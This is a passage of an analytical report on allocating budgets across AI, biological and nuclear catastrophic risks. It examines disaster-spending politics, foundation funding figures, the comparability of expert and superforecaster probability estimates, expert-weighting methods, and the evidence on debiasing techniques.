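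Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings in each election. The president's party did better in counties where relief spending had increased. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

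Preparedness was nonetheless a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the saving per dollar was

(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) = $7.37

A flood barrier keeps working after one cycle, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. With 4 percent yearly interest and 6 percent yearly wear, each cycle's saving is worth about 0.68 times the one before. The sum $7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …) is about $15 for each dollar spent.

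The $15 figure is quite uncertain. The standard error of the 0.105 percent estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27, which doesn't account for possible flaws in the method. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledged that the next dollar would save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects. Because it comes from floods, storms and similar disasters, it isn't a valid estimate for vaccines or nuclear diplomacy.

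Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no votes, although it was just as recent. Counting only spending in the year before the election also made little difference to the results. These findings suggest that voters don't simply forget about disasters. They may remember a flood and still prefer direct payments to flood protection, in which case reminding them of the last disaster won't help much.

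The September 11 attacks also seem to have taken money from preparing for other disasters. Federal spending on natural-disaster preparedness, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra thought the government's shift in focus to terrorism after the attacks probably explained the drop. But the drop depends on excluding the fire grants, most of which were related to terrorism. With them included, preparedness spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

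### What foundations spend

Foundations don't face elections, so they could in principle fund whatever voters ignore. The largest funder in this area is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives mainly on behalf of the foundation Good Ventures. These are recent or widely used figures for each risk:

| Risk | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $450–750 million | 2024 | All philanthropy for AI safety and security, inferred from a comparison with climate giving |
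| AI | Over $1 billion | 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving's commitments only |
| Biological | About $1 billion a year | Around 2023 | Infectious disease work in a broad sense, mostly surveillance, vaccines and research on pathogens |
| Biological | About $40 million a year | Around 2023 | The part of that $1 billion aimed at the worst possible pandemics |
| Biological | Over $150 million | 2026 so far | Coefficient Giving's commitments only |
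| Nuclear | About $47 million a year | 2014–2020 | Private grants on nuclear issues |
| Nuclear | About $30 million a year | Early 2024 | The same, estimated from conversations |

Broadly defined, biological risk got more money than AI risk before 2025, but work on the worst pandemics got less than a tenth as much. The $1 billion estimate is rough, with a plausible range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. Nearly all of that money comes from four funders: the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the vaccine coalition CEPI, which gets much of its money from governments.

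For AI, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a starting point of about $50 million in 2020. The 2024 range in the table comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion, about 20 times as much as AI safety received. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025.

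A single commitment can cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three years, or about $23 million a year. Other totals use narrower definitions. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from $220 million for "strict" AI safety in 2025, less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year.

A smaller donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, divides its money similarly. It allocated about $34 million in 2025, of which 86 percent went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. All other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, got less than 1 percent. The fund used to spread its money more widely and spend more on nuclear risk.

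### The MacArthur Foundation leaves the nuclear field

The nuclear total is small enough that one funder can change it substantially. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts the MacArthur Foundation's share at about $15 million a year, nearly a third of the $47 million. MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final round of grants, which totaled over $30 million from 2020 to 2023 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*).

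Toma expected a new programme at Longview Philanthropy to give about $10 million a year, leaving a gap of about $5 million. MacArthur's exit still hurt grantees, and Rachel Bronson, who then led the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it disruptive in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

Nuclear giving was already falling before the invasion of Ukraine. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists yearly totals from a grants database. Giving rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021, though the 2021 total may be incomplete because foundations often report grants late. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* estimates about $30 million for early 2024, based on conversations with people in the field. That estimate is too rough to show whether giving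 rose or fell by a few million after the invasion, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

In April 2025, five funders pledged up to $10.2 million to a joint nuclear fund. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced the fund in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, saying that support for nuclear research had dwindled despite rising dangers. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that contributions to its programme nearly quadrupled in 2025, to $10.8 million. Much of that money paid for unofficial talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts, but some went to AI and biosecurity.

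### Why AI money grew and nuclear money didn't

Foundations' AI giving grew more than tenfold in six years without an AI disaster, while their nuclear giving stayed small even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Coefficient Giving also more than doubled its biosecurity grants in 2025, before the Congo outbreak. The simple availability account, in which funders respond to whichever disaster comes to mind most easily, explains this giving poorly, though it may explain governments' emergency spending.

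A broader version is harder to rule out, because AI can be vivid without a disaster. The head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI and biosecurity gives several reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, including rapid progress, the rise of AI coding agents, AI companies' revenue and "my own day-to-day use of AI". Using AI every day may make its dangers easier to picture, but it also provides evidence of what AI can do, and the other reasons don't depend on personal experience.

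AI progress fits the timing best. It may also explain part of the growth in biosecurity, since Coefficient Giving cites forecasts that AI systems with expert virology skills would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. In 2025 the funder admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that AI advances were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up". A funder's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but this admission suggests that it did not act out of panic.

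AI progress can also raise AI funding by making particular people rich. In one scenario, which Chuzeville stresses is not a forecast, yearly funding for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation become able to give away their wealth. If something like this happens, AI will get far more money than nuclear risk, partly because arms control doesn't make anyone rich. Coefficient Giving was already expanding partly because it expected new donors, and it was also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals. Some of the growth in AI and biosecurity funding therefore reflects a larger budget rather than a new ranking of risks.

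Tractability, meaning how much progress extra money can buy, could explain the low nuclear total. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising AI projects than people to work on them. In nuclear policy, Toma credited a small community of experts with contributing to New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and argued that more money would achieve more. New START has since expired, which a funder could reasonably see as a sign that such successes don't last or as a reason to fund work on a replacement. In the discussion of *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, one participant guessed that AI and the worst biological risks were still more pressing than nuclear security, and said Open Philanthropy had too few staff to take on every new field.

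Foundations might also avoid risks that governments already pay for. Toma puts US government nuclear spending at $63.4 billion a year, but most of it pays for weapons and does not replace independent research or talks between rivals. This explanation fits biology poorly, because biology attracts both billions of dollars from governments and the largest broad total from foundations. Government money may still affect the value of the next grant. If governments spent $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, MacArthur's exit would have cut total spending by less than half a percent. The exit would then matter only insofar as foundations pay for things governments won't.

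All these explanations are hard to test because there are so few independent decisions to examine. One foundation supplied nearly a third of philanthropic funding for nuclear risk, four funders supply most of it for biosecurity, and Coefficient Giving accounts for a large share for AI. One board changing its mind can therefore look like a trend across a whole field. An office studying its own budget has better evidence, because it can check its old memos to see whether staff had recommended the increase before the disaster.

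## Getting probability estimates that can be compared

Spending records can show an office that nuclear work gets little money, but not whether it gets too little, which depends partly on how likely each catastrophe is. Published estimates are easy to find but hard to compare, because most are answers to different questions. Before comparing two estimates, an analyst should check that they cover the same outcome over the same period, and that the same people gave them in the same format.

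### Matching the questions

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast rare and distant events, asked a group of them for the chance of various disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of all people, roughly 800 million, died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These medians come from an account of the AI results by Hadshar and the Institute:

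| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. These estimates are consistent, since a nuclear war could kill a billion people and still leave survivors in places that weren't bombed. But an analyst who compares catastrophe from one source with extinction from the other could conclude that either is far more dangerous, because the estimates make AI catastrophe 29 times as likely as nuclear extinction and nuclear catastrophe ten times as likely as AI extinction.

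Lower thresholds also make estimates hard to compare. The Institute also asked about pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of humanity. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 4 percent chance of doing so. They gave nuclear weapons the same chance of killing more than 10 percent of humanity, but at that threshold their estimate for engineered pathogens was only 0.8 percent.

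The comparison also depends on the period the forecasts cover. Superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe at 50 times the probability of AI catastrophe by 2030, but only 1.9 times by 2100. Assuming a constant yearly risk is an unreliable way to convert a forecast from one period to another. It works fairly well for nuclear weapons. A 4 percent risk over the 78 years to 2100 comes to about 0.4 percent over the eight years to 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. For AI, the same calculation gives 0.22 percent, 22 times their estimate of 0.01 percent, because they expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030.

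Comparing estimates from different people can be as misleading as comparing estimates that use different thresholds. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Suppose one judge gives AI 10 percent and nuclear war 20 percent, while another gives them 1 and 2 percent. Both think nuclear war is twice as likely as an AI disaster. An analyst who compares the first judge's AI estimate with the second judge's nuclear estimate will conclude that the AI disaster is five times as likely. To avoid this, the office should ask everyone about all three risks and calculate the ratios within each person's answers before combining the ratios across people.

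The office also has to decide how to classify disasters that involve more than one risk. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen and releases it, the deaths could count under AI or biology. Either category is fine if all the judges use the same one, but if they count the deaths under both, the office can't add the two probabilities.

### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters' estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants forecast alone, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October, and the Institute gave prizes for good arguments.

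The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions that ran past 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict other forecasters' answers and score better the closer they get. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found that people using this method forecast as accurately as people rewarded for predicting real outcomes, and that both groups did better than a control group.

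The table gives the medians for 2100. The nuclear figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's account of that part of the tournament.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
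| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The specialists' column combines three groups: about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and seven biological experts. In that column, extinction looks more likely from a pathogen than from nuclear war. But when Williams treated all the experts as one group, they ranked biological risk lowest of the three for both outcomes, as the superforecasters did.

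The biological numbers also came from a different procedure. The Institute worried that debating how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might produce dangerous information, so it asked the biological questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written arguments. This makes the biological numbers less comparable with the AI and nuclear numbers than they appear in the table.

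The widest gap, in percentage points, was over AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Some participants who commented on the Institute's announcement blamed the format. One recalled that teammates were "mostly anonymous usernames" and that feedback took more than a week, by which time the details had faded. Another suspected that team loyalties had made people stubborn. The comments also give dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters.

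The experts' median is also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading danger.

Most of the disagreement between the two sides seems to have been about something other than how soon very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or bring about an equally profound change. Superforecasters then raised their median for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, so the gap shrank only from ninefold to sixfold. Much of the remaining disagreement was presumably about the other points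 that teams had argued over, such as whether an AI system could kill people in remote places and whether humans would give it control of critical systems.

For nuclear weapons, specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for extinction. The Institute suggested that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, than about the chance of war. More climate research, rather than more argument about Russian intentions, could narrow that kind of disagreement.

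Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in their final answers. They apparently thought existing spending had left more cheap work undone on AI than on nuclear risk.

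### Did COVID-19 and Ukraine affect the answers?

The tournament took place in the third year of COVID-19 and the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, so recent events could easily have distorted its forecasts. There is little sign that COVID-19 inflated the biological estimates. Several teams calculated that the historical rate implied a 20 to 24 percent chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, but the superforecasters' median was 3.63 percent. Most forecasters who explained why they went below the historical rate cited modern medicine and other technology. The quick arrival of COVID-19 vaccines may even have lowered the estimate, which would be justified only if the next pathogen is equally easy to vaccinate against.

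The war in Ukraine had a more visible influence on the forecasts. The nuclear scenario that forecasters mentioned most often was Russia using nuclear weapons after a defeat there or a threat to Putin's regime. Some argued that the period until the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous, and others accused them of recency bias.

Superforecasters' estimates allow a rough check on whether the war distorted their forecasts. They gave a 1.5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024, and 4 percent by the end of 2030. That is about 0.7 percent a year through 2024 and 0.4 percent a year from then to 2030. Their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe are not higher in the near term, at about 0.06 percent a year to 2030 and 0.07 percent a year from then to 2050. If the war distorted any of these forecasts, it was probably the short-term one.

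Even that may not be distortion, because a sensible forecaster would expect the risk to be higher during a war and lower afterwards. To measure the war's effect properly, someone would have had to ask the same people the same questions in 2021.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on each of four AI benchmarks.

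| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. But both also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't simply sceptical about technology.

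An office should probably move part of the way from the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk towards the experts'. The benchmarks don't justify adopting the experts' estimate in full, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

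A more careful way to use the results is to keep each group's estimate of extinction risk given AGI and change only the chance of AGI. If the superforecasters' medians belonged to one consistent person, an overall extinction risk of 0.225 percent and a risk of 1 percent given AGI by 2070 would imply at most a 22.5 percent chance of AGI by then. An office that now puts that chance at 90 percent would get an extinction risk of at least 0.9 percent, four times the original. The same method would raise the experts' figure from 2 percent to at least 5.4 percent. Group medians don't have to be consistent with each other, so the results are rough, but this method accounts for evidence about AI progress without treating it as evidence about everything else.

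### Percentages and odds

The Institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, close to the experts' 6 percent. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates fell by a factor of roughly a million, which would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

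The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the drop. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, so that someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely writes 1 percent. People usually see odds used for lotteries and lightning, where one in a million is an ordinary answer. Seeing a few such examples first would strengthen the effect. To separate the two causes, researchers could show some people the examples and ask for percentages, and ask others for odds without showing them the examples.

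*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", even though the probabilities are identical. This is consistent with the survey, where odds produced lower estimates. If odds sound more alarming, someone who wants to express slight concern has to choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But this could hardly explain a factor of a million.

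It is unclear how much the format affects experts. One of the Institute's employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because experts already had views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. But even a thousandth of the effect seen in the public would change estimates by a factor of a thousand. An office comparing AI, biological and nuclear risk can tolerate an error that shrinks all three estimates by the same factor, since the ratios stay the same. It can't assume the error is equal if one estimate comes from a survey that used odds and another from a survey that used percentages.

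The safest course is to collect each answer in both formats and ask judges to resolve any conflict between the two. The odds should all have the same denominator, because people find "50 in 10,000" and "7 in 10,000" much easier to compare than "1 in 200" and "1 in 1,500".

### Newer panels

The Institute's later studies have more specialists but use different thresholds. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. Most of the experts thought such AI was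 years away, but a model reached that level in spring 2025. The 1.5 percent estimate was therefore the relevant one almost as soon as the study came out, except where the safeguards were in place.

In a survey discussed at Harvard's Belfer Center, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people by 2045. In the Institute's 2024 report on nuclear risk, which used the same threshold and date, the median estimate was 5 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters.

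The superforecasters' figure is hard to reconcile with the tournament, where the median was 1.83 percent for a nuclear catastrophe killing some 800 million people by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the chance of the smaller disaster should be higher, and the tournament's five extra years are too few to explain the difference. The two panels had different members and answered at different times. If an estimate changes by a factor of two from one panel to another, an office should not assume that the risk has changed.

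The same kind of check also works on estimates from a single panel. In the tournament, the median biological expert expected no biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet gave a 10.25 percent chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity. Laboratory accidents and a longer time horizon could explain some of the difference. Williams also suggested that people may not connect their overall estimates with the particular ways a disaster could happen.

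For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a wave in which members answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 that they had first answered in summer 2025. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next wave, in which members estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity, both from any source and directly from AI. The 2022 tournament used the same death toll. If the Institute repeats these questions after a disaster, it will have earlier answers to compare with the new ones, which nobody had for Ukraine.

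Even a good panel's forecasts can be reported misleadingly. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword a result in *Introducing LEAP* after publication because it had presented predictions of what panel members would say as probabilities of the outcome. Suppose a member is sure that AI progress will be moderate but that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. The correct answer for that member to give is 25 percent, even though the member does not think there is a 25 percent chance of rapid progress.

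### What 272 AI experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert survey that used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, out of a list of 24, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

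The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the experts lowered both to 12 percent, but they still put five risks above 10 percent and none below 5 percent.

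These numbers are far higher than those from the tournament, where AI experts gave a 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and superforecasters gave 0.01 percent. Most of the difference could come from the definitions. In the Delphi study, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the cost threshold. An expert could give a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe because a cyberattack might be that expensive, and still agree with the superforecasters about the chance of 800 million deaths.

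The method of averaging also differs. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament's figures are medians. If five judges answer 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 40 percent, the median is 1 percent but the mean is 9.3 percent. Both methods are valid, but a few very worried people can raise a mean a lot without affecting the median.

A reader also cannot add up the 18 risks to get an overall probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent if the risks were independent, but might be as low as 21.5 percent if one event could cause all of them at once. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and warned that the outcomes were probably correlated.

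At the end of the study, every expert also picked the three risks that worried them most. Relying too much on AI or using it unsafely ranked eighth on this list but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggested that salience might explain such differences, because experts chose their top worries from all 24 risks, including those outside their expertise. They also suggested that experts might care about things the severity scale left out.

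Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't distinguish between them. Different people produced the two rankings, because only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. To test for salience, researchers would need each expert to rate the severity of all 24 risks and also choose three. They could then see whether the experts' worries followed their own ratings or the news.

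### Ways to combine judgments

Delphi rounds are inexpensive and help correct misunderstandings. If one expert has counted an AI-designed pathogen as a biological risk and another as an AI risk, they can discover this in the second round. But all the experts' answers count equally, including those from people who are bad at estimating probabilities, and Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

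The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to better-calibrated experts. Experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think has a 5 percent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 5 percent chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

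The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose Ana's 20 answers fall into the four intervals as 2, 8, 7 and 3, and Ben's as 5, 5, 5 and 5. If *s* is the share in each interval and *p* the expected share, the analyst calculates

2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ana's total is about 4.0, for a score of 0.27. Ben's is 20.4, for a score of 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Even if Ben's ranges were twice as informative, Ana would get almost a thousand times as much weight, so nobody can gain influence just by sounding certain.

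The experts' weights then depend on the seed questions, which should resemble the real question, but there are no past AI catastrophes to draw on. In the 2022 tournament, seed questions about AI benchmarks would probably have favoured the AI experts, who gave much higher probabilities to what happened, while questions drawn from all 38 scored topics would have given the two groups similar weights. The method works better for parts of the problem that have records to test people on, such as how long it takes to detect an outbreak or how often warning systems fail.

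Tournaments add debate and rewards, but a good reciprocal score may not show skill at forecasting the risks themselves. In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The median estimate for AI catastrophe was 3 percent among the five best-scoring AI experts, compared with 12 percent among all AI experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did best on this measure by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them already knew. Their scores may therefore reflect that familiarity more than an ability to predict the future.

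AI forecasters have caught up with professionals in at least one regular comparison, run on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In spring 2025, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems there by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). Superforecasters may still be ahead of AI. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters and the public and started with 1,000 questions. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputed the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of when superforecasters expected AI to beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer.

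AI systems can answer the same question hundreds of times in different formats, so an office could easily test whether asking for odds gives different results from asking for percentages. If nobody recorded an estimate before a disaster, the office could also ask for one from a model whose training ended before the disaster and that has no access to newer information. Nobody seems to have shown that this works for catastrophic risks, and estimates from several models trained on similar text are not independent.

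Some habits that win forecasting contests are unsuitable for estimating the risk of catastrophes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the stronger winners among AI forecasters in autumn 2025 were best distinguished by capping their predictions, which means refusing to go above or below certain limits. Capping protects a forecaster from a very bad score on an ordinary question. But a system that never goes below 1 percent will report a one-in-10,000 risk as 1 percent, and an office might mistake that limit for an estimate.

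### Forecasts that nobody can score

With all these methods, forecasts of catastrophe can rarely be scored. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.01 percent. If nothing happens, that outcome favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.01. It would take about 300 such forecasts, independent of each other and all ending without a catastrophe, to favour the second forecaster by 20 to one.

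*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike past events for them to justify a probability. This is a strong objection to quoting 0.38 percent or 3 percent as a measurement, but a weaker one to using estimates to compare options. An office that gives AI a third of its budget has already judged the risk, even if it never writes down a number. It can at least check whether its choice would change if the true figure were near the bottom or the top of the range. Past cases are only somewhat more helpful for nuclear risk, since many tournament forecasters took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe as zero and disagreed about how to proceed from there.

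Forecasts of smaller events can be scored sooner. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected about two declared international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. At the end of November 2026, the Congo outbreak was about 4,000 deaths short of counting.

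## Which debiasing methods work

A week after a disaster, people can give distorted answers to even a carefully worded question. Debiasing means helping people avoid such errors, and some methods improve judgment. But researchers have mostly tested the best methods on ordinary forecasts, or on biases other than availability bias, so an office has to decide how far the results apply to a board discussing Ebola.

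### Warnings

The easiest method is to tell people about the availability heuristic before they answer, but this made almost no difference when Lichtenstein and colleagues tried it with people estimating how common different causes of death are.

A lesson on probability helped a little with overconfidence, a related problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. In the first experiment, people who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were right only 81 percent of the time. In the second, a new group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, and was right 84 percent of the time at the same odds. This group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions and got 17 percent of those wrong, though odds that high imply an error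 rate of at most 2 percent.

### Writing down a base rate first

A more promising method is to have each judge write down a historical rate before anyone discusses the latest event. Suppose a judge counts the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, writes "about 2 percent a year", then reads about the Congo outbreak and writes "4 percent". Colleagues can then ask what about the outbreak justified doubling the figure. If the judge had written only the second number, nobody could tell how much the news had affected it.

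The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which some forecasters, chosen at random, received 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them to look for a reference class, average several estimates and avoid errors such as neglecting base rates. The forecasters then predicted whether certain events would happen, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

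Forecasters received Brier scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a yes-or-no question, the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a 90 percent forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores at different stages of questions that were open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
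| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Training improved accuracy overall in both years, though in year 2 trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones during a question's first week. The gains were modest. Improving a score from 0.40 to 0.36 is like giving the correct answer a probability of 58 percent instead of 55 percent every time. But the course took less than an hour and still helped months later, although forecasters could reread the material at any time.

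Chang, Chen and colleagues followed a forecasting tournament for four years and found that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016). In *Better forecasting*, Collins says there is limited evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions, and calls this result a rare exception.

The course taught several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from base rates. Chang and colleagues said future research should test the parts of the course separately. They did find that forecasters who reported using comparison classes more often were more accurate, but people can misremember how they reached a forecast.

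In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied the explanations forecasters wrote when they made their predictions. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in these explanations. For a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile in summer 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The best forecasters used more comparison classes, and so did people who had received training. This fits the idea that base rates help, but good forecasters may also be accurate for other reasons.

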